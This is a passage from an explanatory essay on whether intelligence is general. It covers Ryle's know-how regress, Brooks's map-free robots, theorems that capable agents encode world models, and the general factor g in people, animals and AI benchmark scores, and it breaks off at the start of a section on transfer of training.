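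Stanley and Williamson keep the second premise and restrict the first to intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. Similarly, a driver may think that the light is red without intending to think it. If contemplation can happen unintentionally, it doesn't need know-how of its own, and the regress stops. In an earlier reply, the philosopher Carl Ginet denies the third premise. People leaving a room use their knowledge that turning the knob will open the door, but they usually turn it without thinking about it.

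These replies work against the regress as reconstructed, but some philosophers have built a new regress around performances that are intelligent without being intentional, such as remembering to check the blind spot when reversing a car. If using the right knowledge at the right time is itself an intelligent performance, it seems to require know-how whether or not it is intentional. Defenders of Stanley and Williamson can answer that such a performance is only evidence of know-how, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age, and that know-how doesn't have to guide it.

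They have more trouble explaining why knowing facts isn't enough. Suppose an instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner that he could swim that way too. The beginner now knows of a way to swim, but he would still drown. The usual reply is that he must know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation". Critics find this idea obscure or suspect that it brings know-how back in under another name. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese compares it to a computer program that breaks a task down into steps the system can already carry out. Her comparison makes the idea clearer, but it also means that nobody can represent a task practically without being able to do it, which is close to Ryle's own view.

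The two sides may also mean different things by knowing that something is so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle meant considering recipes and other instructions to guide one's actions. The person in Ginet's example, who opens a door automatically, considers no instructions, so he is not a counterexample to Ryle. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, is less conciliatory and holds that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously.

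Ryle seems to have shown that deliberation can't come before every intelligent action. But an agent that never deliberates might still need a lot of information about the world, stored in how it responds to things, and neither side of this debate has settled how much.

### Brooks's robots

In the 1980s, most mobile robots built a detailed internal map from their sensor readings, planned a route on it and then moved, often very slowly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wanted to find out how little an agent could manage with, so he and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built robots without a central map or planner. He defended the approach in *Intelligence without representation* (1991).

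One of the first robots, Allen, measured distances with a ring of sonar sensors. Its lowest layer of control kept it from hitting things. The layer treated every sonar echo as a push away from the object that caused it, with nearer objects pushing harder, and moved the robot in the direction of the combined push. A separate reflex stopped the robot when something was directly in front of it. With this layer alone, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurried away.

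The second layer made Allen wander by choosing a random direction about every ten seconds. It needed no information about obstacles, because the robot added the chosen direction to the pushes from the first layer and so swerved round chairs. The third layer used the sonar to find distant places and steered the robot towards them. It overrode the second layer's random directions but left avoiding obstacles to the first. Since the first layer kept pushing the robot off course, the third had to keep measuring how far the wheels had carried it and correcting the heading.

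No part of Allen held a description of the room. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A stored map goes out of date when somebody moves a chair, whereas a robot that looks again finds the chair in its new place. He thought layers like Allen's, added one at a time and tested in the real world at each stage, could eventually produce all intelligent behaviour.

Allen is good evidence that a robot can cross a cluttered room without a map of it. It is much weaker evidence for the larger claim, partly because of its third layer. To keep heading for a place while steering around furniture, Allen had to keep track of where the place was relative to itself. This is a very small piece of information about something the robot's sensors may not be detecting at that moment, but it functions as a representation.

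The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio turned this kind of weakness into a general objection in *Doing without Representing?* (1994). They argued that opponents of representation had chosen problems in which everything relevant can be sensed. They described two sorts of problem that are instead "representation-hungry". Some concern things that are absent, don't exist or might have happened, such as planning next month's journey or working out what would have happened if the brakes had failed. Others require an agent to respond in the same way to things that share no simple physical feature. For example, a burglar who takes only valuable things has to treat a stamp, a violin and a ring as the same kind of object, although no sensor detects value.

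For problems of the first sort, such as planning next month's journey, looking again doesn't help because the journey hasn't happened yet. An agent could keep notes on paper instead of in its head, but somebody has to write them and the agent has to know what they stand for. Clark and Toribio's objection is compatible with Brooks's account of obstacle avoidance, but it limits how far anyone can extrapolate from that account, since a large part of what people call intelligence, including nearly all of science and law, deals with absent or abstract things.

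### Whether intelligence needs a goal in the world

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward), ties intelligence to action even more closely. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, he argued that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and he endorsed the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In his view, large language models have no real goal, because predicting the next word of a text changes nothing in the world.

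Patel replied that developers also use rewards to train these models to solve mathematical problems, which gives the models the goal of getting the answer right. Sutton answered that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves.

That is a fair point about what such training teaches, but it changes the question from whether a system has a goal to what kind of goal it has. It would also be odd to say that a mathematician needs no intelligence for her proofs because they don't move anything.

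A weather model is another difficult case for Sutton's definition. It forecasts wind and waves across an ocean and has no goals. If an engineer adds a short routine that uses the forecasts to choose the fastest route for a ship, the combined system pursues a goal in the world. It is now a candidate for intelligence on Sutton's definition, although nearly all the difficult work was in producing the forecasts, which haven't changed. Sutton could reasonably say that only the combined system should be credited with intelligence, and that an agent at sea can discover its errors by acting on its predictions. That is a good argument that acting helps a system learn, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is worthless until someone acts on it.

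The example also shows that a good model needs only a small addition to become an agent. Researchers have recently proved a result about the reverse, getting from a good agent to a model.

### A theorem about capable agents

The term "world model" has become vague. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people use it for video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and that one can even regard a policy as implicitly containing a model.

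Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model narrowly. They treat the world as a set of states. In each state the agent can take various actions, and each action leads to other states with certain probabilities. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities, each within a stated distance of the true value. An accurate picture of the present state doesn't qualify, because it doesn't include how likely each action is to lead to each other state.

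The agents in the theorem are goal-conditioned: their policy takes a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and its depth is the number of simple goals in the sequence. Goals can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

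The agent may have a failure rate, δ, on goals up to a maximum depth, n. For each of these goals, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can work out the probabilities of such an agent's world from its choices alone. The observer does this by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens on half of all pushes, and can also press a red or a blue button. The observer asks it either to press red first and then have the door open on at most 11 of 25 pushes, or to press blue first and then have the door open on more than 11. The robot can't change how likely the door is to open, so the best it can do is choose the likelier alternative.

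| Number in the goal | Red: door opens at most that often | Blue: door opens more often | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 34.5% | 65.5% | blue |
| 12 | 50% | 50% | either |
| 13 | 65.5% | 34.5% | red |

As the observer raises the number, the robot switches from blue to red at 12 or 13. Dividing the switch point by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52, close to the true probability of 0.5. If the door opened on 90% of pushes, the best first move would change from blue to red at 23. A failure rate of 0.1 does not change where the switch occurs in the table, because an agent that chose red at 11 would have little more than half the best possible chance of success. With a higher failure rate, the switch could come earlier or later, making the estimate less exact.

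By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the observer can reconstruct all the probabilities. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate, the error satisfies

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The goal in the door example has a depth of 51, because each of the 25 pushes counts as two steps (getting to the door and pushing it, then the outcome) and the first press of a button adds one. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. The error in the example was only 0.02, but the bound has to hold for every environment of this type. Reducing the bound tenfold, to about 0.0105, takes a hundred times as many pushes (2,500, for a goal depth of 5,001).

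Greater depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but at depth 5,001 it still reveals the door's probability to within about 0.032.

The bound is less informative for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the bound at depth 51 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.021, roughly twice the probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard at that depth without having learnt that the transition ever happens.

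In a companion theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that optimises only the next step needs no world model, even to act perfectly, because it only has to identify the best action, not how good that action is. If the left lever is more likely than the right to open a gate, the agent should pull the left one, whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. If all actions have the same effect, every choice is optimal, so the agent's choices reveal nothing about what that effect is.

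The older "good regulator" theorem of Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby (1970) seemed to show that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. But Richens and colleagues object that its notion of a model is so weak that a controller that does the same thing in every state could qualify. Under their own theorem, the agent must at least carry the information needed to predict what happens next.

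### What the theorem means for Brooks

Richens and colleagues present their result as an answer to Brooks. They conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, meaning that an agent cannot become broadly capable without learning how its world works.

The either-or goals show why looking again is not enough. The robot has to press a button before it has pushed the door, so it can't yet learn anything from the door. This is a representation-hungry problem in Clark and Toribio's sense, because the right choice depends on events that haven't happened yet. Allen never faced such a choice. Its lowest layer responded to current sonar echoes, which is much closer to the case where an agent needs no model.

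Brooks could accept the theorem and keep much of his view. Richens and colleagues state that they have proved only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A tide table contains information about the Moon's movements, some of which an astronomer could extract, but a fisherman who uses the table to decide when to sail isn't reasoning about the Moon. Similarly, an agent could be an enormous list that gives the right action for every goal and history. The list would contain the probabilities, but no component of the agent would represent them, and Brooks objected to components that do.

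For the same reason, the theorem doesn't settle the older argument about know-how. An agent can carry detailed information about its world in how it acts, as Ryle would expect, without ever consulting it as a set of propositions. A full list of that information would be impossibly long for any rich environment, so a real agent with broad skills must store it more compactly. It might do so with a predictive model that it consults, but the proof doesn't establish this. Researchers have to look inside the agent to find out.

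An experiment by Richens and colleagues doesn't settle it either. They generated one random environment with 20 states and five actions and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience in it. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities fairly well. With goals of depth 50, its average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. This is encouraging evidence that the method works on imperfect agents. But the researchers built the agents to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment couldn't show whether an agent built differently would acquire one.

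The theorem supports LeCun's view that an agent with distant goals must be able to predict the consequences of its actions. Richens and colleagues take it as a reason to build agents with explicit models, as he recommends. But if every sufficiently capable agent acquires the information needed for prediction anyway, training only for performance may produce it too. Experiments would have to show whether explicit models achieve this faster or with fewer resources.

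### The assumptions behind the proof

The first proof applies to a finite world whose probabilities never change, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees exactly which state it is in. It also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. A kitchen meets hardly any of these conditions, because people move things, drawers hide their contents, and no one can restore a broken egg.

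Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of these assumptions. In his version the agent may choose its actions at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two buttons would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and we could learn nothing from its choices. Random choice also makes the estimates less accurate. For the door, with a failure rate of 0.1, his bound on the error is about 0.19 for 25 pushes and 0.013 for 2,500.

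Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The goal about 25 pushes allows millions of different sequences of openings and failures, but he needs only goals with two alternatives, such as one success or a run of failures. Suppose an agent always chooses the likelier alternative. If it chooses 21 failures in a row over one success, but one success over 22 failures in a row, the probability of success must be between about 0.099 and 0.103.

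The extension to worlds that the agent can't fully see is less convincing. Cifuentes proves that the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which he calls counterintuitive. The proof works because he states the goals in terms of the hidden states. The agent has to know the probabilities when it makes its first choice, but afterwards it can do no better than move at random until it happens to reach the right place. It may achieve the goal without noticing. If the goals concerned only what the agent can observe, an optimal agent in such a world wouldn't need to know the probabilities. Cifuentes also suspects that the result might fail if the agent had to hurry, since moving at random would no longer be a good strategy.

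His world is still finite, with probabilities that never change. The goals in both proofs are also peculiar. Asking an agent whether it would rather have a door open at most 11 times or more than 11 times is very nearly asking it for the probability. A good household robot might fetch, carry and clean for years and be hopeless at such bets. It wouldn't be a counterexample, because the theorem applies only to agents that can handle these goals, but it would be more like the agents engineers want to build.

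### Narrow and broad agents

Under the theorems, narrow agents can have very different designs. A thermostat that responds to the present temperature needs no model, and neither does a robot that only has to avoid the next obstacle. A chess engine is just as narrow, since it needs to know only about chess, but its goal lies many moves ahead, so it needs accurate information about what follows from each move. The need for a model therefore depends at least as much on how far ahead an agent's goals lie as on how many kinds of task it performs.

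A broad agent with distant goals does need a model of the world. The more states and actions its goals involve, the more of the world's probabilities its policy must encode, and Richens and colleagues infer that its knowledge of the world limits how capable it can be. Where events are too unpredictable or data too scarce for anyone to learn a good model in advance, they expect the agent to have to learn as it goes, only as fast as the world responds. This gives the specialist view some support, since a narrow domain is usually easier to learn. But an agent that has learnt a good model for one set of goals can in principle use it to pursue any other goal in the same environment, which makes it easier to broaden further.

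"General" in the title of the paper by Richens and colleagues refers to breadth across many goals in one unchanging environment, but not the ability to cope with a new one. In earlier work, Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learnt what causes what. A sailor can plan well knowing only that a falling barometer and a coming storm go together, but if someone tampers with the barometer, he also has to know that its reading doesn't cause the storm.

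## Do abilities go together? Correlations in people, animals and AI models

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, though psychologists disagree about why. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904, after comparing children's marks in school subjects with one another and with their ability to tell musical notes apart. Other researchers have since found it in many populations and cultures (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). They call it the positive manifold, meaning that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively.

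Spearman thought a single capacity caused the correlations between abilities, and he later described it as a kind of mental energy. If he was right, people have at least one important domain-general mechanism, but the same correlations can arise without one.

### How g is calculated

Suppose a large group of people take four tests: vocabulary, arithmetic, matrices (completing a pattern of shapes) and digit span (repeating a list of digits from memory). A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The correlations in this table are invented, but their average of 0.49 is realistic. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) cites an average of 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests.

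| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | | |
| Matrices | 0.56 | 0.49 | |
| Digit span | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Factor analysis looks for a hidden quantity, in this case g, that could account for such a table. It gives each test a loading, which is the test's correlation with g. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.7 for matrices and 0.6 for digit span fit this table exactly. For example, the predicted correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, which matches the table.

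Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that g accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49%, 49% and 36%, an average of 49.5%. Real tables don't fit this neatly, and researchers usually also find smaller factors for groups of similar tests, such as verbal ones. Ilić and Gignac put g's usual share in people at 40 to 50%.

Many studies of AI models use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most. The first component includes some variation specific to single tests, so it accounts for a higher share of the variation, 62% for the table above. The share also depends on the number of tests. If every pair among k tests correlates at r, the first component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variation. With r at 0.49, that is 62% for four tests but 52% for twenty. With four uncorrelated tests, it would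 still be 25%.

### A general factor without a general cause

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that explains it. Spearman believed he could infer psychological g from psychometric g because of a pattern in the correlations. If we divide the four tests into two pairs and multiply the pairs' correlations, we get the same result however we choose the pairs. For example, 0.56 × 0.42 and 0.48 × 0.49 are both 0.2352. A single common factor produces this pattern, so Spearman took the pattern as evidence that such a factor existed.

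In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that overlap between tests also produces this pattern. Suppose the mind contains 100 elements, perhaps small pieces of knowledge or skill. People differ in the strength of each, and strength in one doesn't predict strength in another. A test score is the total strength of the elements the test uses. Each test uses elements picked at random, with 64 for vocabulary, 49 each for arithmetic and matrices, and 36 for digit span.

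On average, 49% of the vocabulary test's 64 elements, or 31.36, will also belong to the arithmetic test. The correlation between two such totals is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two tests' sizes, which here is 31.36/√(64 × 49), or 0.56. The same calculation for the other five pairs reproduces the rest of the table, even though this imaginary mind has no general capacity.

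The model produces sizeable correlations only if each test draws on a large part of the mind. If each test used only five elements out of 100, the average correlation would be 0.05. So the positive manifold is evidence against a mind made of separate compartments, one for each kind of test, whose strengths vary independently.

A second explanation is that abilities help one another grow. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed this in 2006 and called it mutualism. A child with a larger vocabulary understands more of a mathematics lesson, and learning mathematics may improve reasoning that helps with reading. In their model, each ability has its own limit, independent of the other limits, but grows more when the other abilities are stronger.

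For example, suppose each of four abilities ends up at its own limit plus 0.15 times the sum of the other three. Raising the limit for vocabulary by 10 points then raises vocabulary by about 11.1 points and each of the others by about 2.4. If the four limits are uncorrelated and vary equally, the final levels of the abilities correlate at about 0.46, which is within the usual range for people.

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is closer to Spearman's view. They think that tests draw on many processes. Some, such as mentally rotating a shape, serve a single domain. Others control attention and hold information in mind, and nearly all difficult tests need several of these. The control processes act as bottlenecks, because strength elsewhere cannot make up for a weak one. Suppose someone keeps the rules of a puzzle in mind on 60% of attempts and handles its spatial part on 90%.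 If the two are independent, she solves 54% of such puzzles, and perfecting her spatial skill would raise that only to 60%.

People who take g to be a cause differ over what it is. Arthur Jensen, the best known of them, identified it with processing speed or neural efficiency, and others identify it with a particular network in the brain. One argument for g as a cause is that independently built sets of tests give nearly the same g, and Krakauer cites correlations above 0.95. But Thomson's model gives a similar result. If each test draws on a random half of 100 elements, the total scores on two sets of 20 tests correlate at about 0.95, because each set samples nearly all the elements.

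Twin studies also find that genetic differences affecting one ability tend to affect the others. Defenders of a causal g see this as support, but overlap between tests can also explain it, because genes that influence an element affect performance on every test that draws on that element.

Mutualism faces a more damaging objection. If abilities become correlated because each one improves the others, the correlations should grow stronger as children develop. Gignac tested this in 2014 and reported that the general factor was about as strong in small children as in adults. Most of the mutual improvement might happen very early, but that makes the theory harder to test. A defender of g can object to process overlap theory by saying that if nearly every difficult test depends on a few control processes, those processes are the general cause Spearman was looking for. Kovacs and Conway would answer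 that there are several of these processes, and that a person can be strong in one and weak in another.

The disagreement on this last point is smaller than it looks. Process overlap theory includes several domain-general mechanisms rather than a single one. Mutualism and Thomson's sampling theory can explain the correlations without any, and the correlations alone don't show which theory is right.

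### Animals

Researchers have found a general factor in mice, dogs, orangutans and deer, but there is little evidence for one in most species. Poirier and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, collected 555 correlations between animals' scores on pairs of cognitive tasks. The average was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), and they concluded that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak.

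If ten tests all correlated with one another at 0.185, the first component would account for about 27% of the variation. It would account for 10% if the tests were unrelated, and over half if they correlated as strongly as tests do in people.

Poor measurement could account for much of the gap. A bird that solves a puzzle on Monday may ignore it on Tuesday, and such noise lowers correlations. If, for illustration, only 40% of the variation in each task's scores were stable from one occasion to the next, a true correlation of 0.46 would appear as about 0.185. A low observed correlation is therefore compatible with a true one as high as in humans. Hunger or boldness could instead raise correlations, because a hungry or bold animal may do better on every task with a food reward, however clever it is.

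In *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), Judith Burkart and colleagues made a case for general intelligence in animals. They reviewed studies of rodents and primates and judged them consistent with a general factor, but warned that nobody had yet shown that the factor in primates represents general intelligence. They also argued that an adult animal's specialised skills need not be innate. The animal may have acquired them by general learning and then practised them until they became fast and automatic, as people do with reading.

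That point about specialisation is useful and doesn't depend on the correlations. The article's weakness is that it draws on at least three notions of generality. One is a factor among individuals of the same species. Another is a factor among species, as in the finding that primate species known for using tools also tend to be known for learning from one another. The third is a domain-general learning mechanism.

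None of these implies the others. Species with larger brains may do better at both tool use and social learning even if, among chimpanzees, the best tool users are no better than average at learning from others. David Shuker and colleagues raised a related objection in the same journal, arguing that the article confuses a statistical pattern in behaviour with the kind of process that produced it.

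The choice of tests is also a problem. The Max Planck Institute's *More Than One Cognition* describes a paper that criticises comparative psychologists for overvaluing human-like abilities and assuming that skills cluster in other animals as they do in people. Testing a food-hoarding bird mostly on human sorts of puzzles may miss its memory for thousands of hiding places. That memory could be excellent without predicting how well the bird does at anything else.

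### AI models

Since 2023, researchers have treated AI models like people taking a set of tests, using benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample. They took 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. The 12 tests covered subjects such as mathematics, law, history and common sense. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, far above the human figure. The lowest was 0.35, between two mathematics tests, and the highest was 0.99, between two collections of general knowledge questions. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors under the general one, for reasoning, mathematics, reading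 and specialised knowledge, but that structure did not fit the data. They ended up with one general factor and a weaker one that combined reading and knowledge.

The correlations are high partly because chance had little effect on the scores. AI models don't get tired, and some of the tests had thousands of questions. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. They also didn't test spatial ability, which a thorough human test would include.

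Newer studies cover models and benchmarks from 2025 and 2026. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Louis Yiven Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both use scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models under uniform conditions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses scores gathered from developers' announcements and public leaderboards. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) and *Messier* (2026) focus on tasks that take a model many steps, such as repairing software. The table gives the share of variation that the first factor or component explained in each study.

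| Study | Models | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, one complete subset | 11 | 7 | 78% |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | 8 | 54 | 74% |
| *Messier* | 55 | 5 groups | 55% |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first two come from factor analysis and the rest from principal components or a close equivalent. Krakauer's 90% is partly due to using only five tests. Several of the studies also include the same well-known models, so their results are not independent.

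Still, AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with about a quarter of the possible scores available. They found that 131 of the benchmarks correlated positively with the first component. A model's scores on five benchmarks predicted its other reported scores with a median error of about four percentage points. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not much lower than the 0.79 within a category.

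*Messier* is the main exception. Its 55% comes from sorting benchmarks into five broad groups, such as programming and office work. When the researchers ranked the models on each individual benchmark instead, the first component explained only 25 to 33.5% of the variance. But most models had scores for only some benchmarks, and the researchers filled each gap with an average rank. This makes the benchmarks look less related than they are, so the true share is probably higher.

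### Whether a second dimension matters

A strong general factor doesn't rule out others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that adding a second dimension improved their predictions of missing scores, while adding a third made them worse. The second dimension separated benchmarks for coding and long documents from those for competition mathematics and searching the web. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a similar second component, of borderline significance. Models that scored high on it did well at tasks requiring many actions but badly at vision and mathematics. "Claudiness" refers to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, which often had that profile.

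Zhu tested whether benchmarks of paid work, such as professional assignments and customer-service tasks that require a model to use tools, form a group of their own. Under the statistical rule he had chosen in advance, they did not, and one general factor was enough. He then tried to predict each work benchmark from the other 11. A simple average of a model's other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The three-factor figure held up under the best-fitting prediction methods, but two other methods favoured the simple average. So acting on a task over many steps does not stand out as a separate ability in these data, though there is probably some finer structure.

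Krakauer makes the stronger claim that models are becoming specialised beneath the general factor. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released after September 2024. The second group contained only four models, too few to establish a trend. When he removed the first component from the scores, the remainders were mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24, which he reads as a sign of hidden trade-offs. But the five benchmarks in this analysis had almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to nearly zero. Five sets of scores with similar spread that always sum to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25, whether or not there are trade-offs.

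The positive correlations that remain after this step are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science, and simple arithmetic problems still correlated with writing short programs, which looks like a real grouping.

Models' scores on tests unlike the usual benchmarks can be almost unrelated to their scores on those benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* gave models a version of the matrices test with images, and their scores had a correlation of 0.09 with their averages on ordinary benchmarks. It tested at most ten models, so the true correlation might be moderate. But *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* also points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models. An ordering of tasks by difficulty that works for models may therefore fail badly when people are included.

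### Size, time and training data

The correlations among AI models may have causes that do not exist in the same form among people, such as model size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is often a stand-in for size. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48.

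Release dates may also explain part of the correlation. Developers release better models every few months, so in a sample that spans several years, the newer models will tend to beat the older ones on tests of all kinds. In Zhu's data, a model's release date accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. When he removed the effect of date, the factor's share of the variation that tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models the size of that drop is very uncertain. Krakauer made a similar adjustment, and his first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%.

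The general factor survives both corrections in a weaker form, but it isn't obvious that the corrections are right. A larger network may really be better at many things because it is larger, just as newer models include real improvements. If extra parameters help with law, arithmetic and programming alike, that is evidence against the view that these tasks have to compete for them, and treating size purely as a nuisance variable discards that evidence.

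The effect of training data is harder to separate out. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which contain legal arguments, computer code and medical advice. A model that has learnt more of this material will know more about each subject, even if the subjects have nothing in common. Companies also know which benchmarks their customers will look at, and a rich company can pay for practice material for every benchmark. For reasons like these, Ilić and Gignac avoid calling their factor "intelligence" and leave open whether models mainly show achievement.

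A more basic problem with using these studies to show that models are general is that a correlation across models describes how the models differ from one another, not how broad any one model's abilities are. Suppose five companies copy AlphaZero's method and each train separate networks for chess, shogi and Go. The company with the largest budget will probably have the best network for each game, and the one with the smallest budget the worst. The companies' scores for the three games will then correlate almost perfectly, although no network can play more than one of them.

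Correlations also don't measure how well models perform. Three models that score 1%, 2% and 3% in law and 2%, 4% and 6% in medicine have perfectly correlated scores, but all three are useless in both subjects. If every model scored 95% on every test, researchers would find no correlation and no general factor because the scores wouldn't vary, even though every model would be competent across the whole range of tests. To learn how broad a model's abilities are, researchers have to look at its scores on many very different tasks. The high average correlation mainly shows that they could predict the model's scores on similar benchmarks without running them all.

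### General ability and job performance

Psychologists can also check whether people's general ability predicts success beyond tests. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published the most influential estimates in 1998, drawing on 85 years of research. They put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, as high as for any other method of choosing among applicants with no experience of the job.

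That figure depends on a correction. Researchers can compare test scores with performance only for people who were hired. If the employer hired mostly high scorers, the employees' scores differ less than the applicants' did, and this lowers the correlation. The standard correction uses U, the spread of the applicants' scores divided by the spread of the employees':

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{U r}{\sqrt{1 + (U^2 - 1)\,r^2}}$$

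For instance, a correlation of 0.25 among employees becomes 0.36 if applicants' scores were 1.5 times as spread out as employees' scores, and stays at 0.25 if the spreads were equal.

Researchers seldom know U for each study, so they have borrowed typical values from other studies. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argue that this has often made the corrections much too large. Many of the original studies were concurrent studies, in which researchers tested people who already had the job. Employers had usually not used the test to hire these people, so hiring should not have narrowed the range of scores very much. Sackett and colleagues recommend not correcting such studies unless there is credible information about U. Their revised estimates are lower for most methods.

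| Measure | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Sample of the work itself | 0.54 | 0.33 |

General ability fell further than the other three, except for work samples. All three now rank above it, though work samples are only slightly ahead. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions, usually about situations that arise in the job. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, from SIOP, the American society of work psychologists, reports that Sackett considers his article the most important of his career and a "course correction" for the field.

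*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenges the case for leaving concurrent studies uncorrected. An employer who never used an ability test may still have selected for ability indirectly, by asking for a degree or good marks, and people who can't do the work tend to leave. Both would narrow the range of ability among the employees studied. So some correction is probably needed, but without the applicants' scores nobody can say how large it should be. The best estimate for general ability may lie between the two estimates in the table.

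Measures fitted to the job do well in the new ranking, as the specialist view would predict. But a job knowledge test measures what people have already learnt, and some may have learnt more partly because of their general ability. Such a test is also no use for comparing people who have never done the work. A structured interview can pick up general reasoning and social skill as well as knowledge of the job.

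A correlation of 0.31 is still substantial for a short test not tied to any particular occupation. Critics of the revision also object that it doesn't account for job complexity. Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51 was for jobs of medium complexity, and their estimates ranged from 0.23 for unskilled work to 0.58 for professional and managerial work. If that gradient is real, general ability matters most in jobs that require the most learning.

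## Does training on one task help with others? Experiments on people and machines

A training experiment can show whether a course in reasoning would improve people's work, which a correlation between general ability and job performance can't. Researchers test people on one task, train a randomly chosen half of them on another, and then retest everyone on the first. If the trained half improves more, the training is very probably the reason.

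Psychologists call improvement on tasks similar to the practised one near transfer, and improvement on very different ones far transfer. A woman who practises remembering digits and gets better at remembering letters shows near transfer. If the practice also makes her better at geometry, that is far transfer. Far transfer should be common if intelligence is a single capacity that exercise strengthens like a muscle.

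### Estimating areas and marking words

The American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this idea in 1901. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, they point out that two abilities might correlate because of inborn capacities, even if practising one does not improve the other, so they trained people to test the effect of practice directly.

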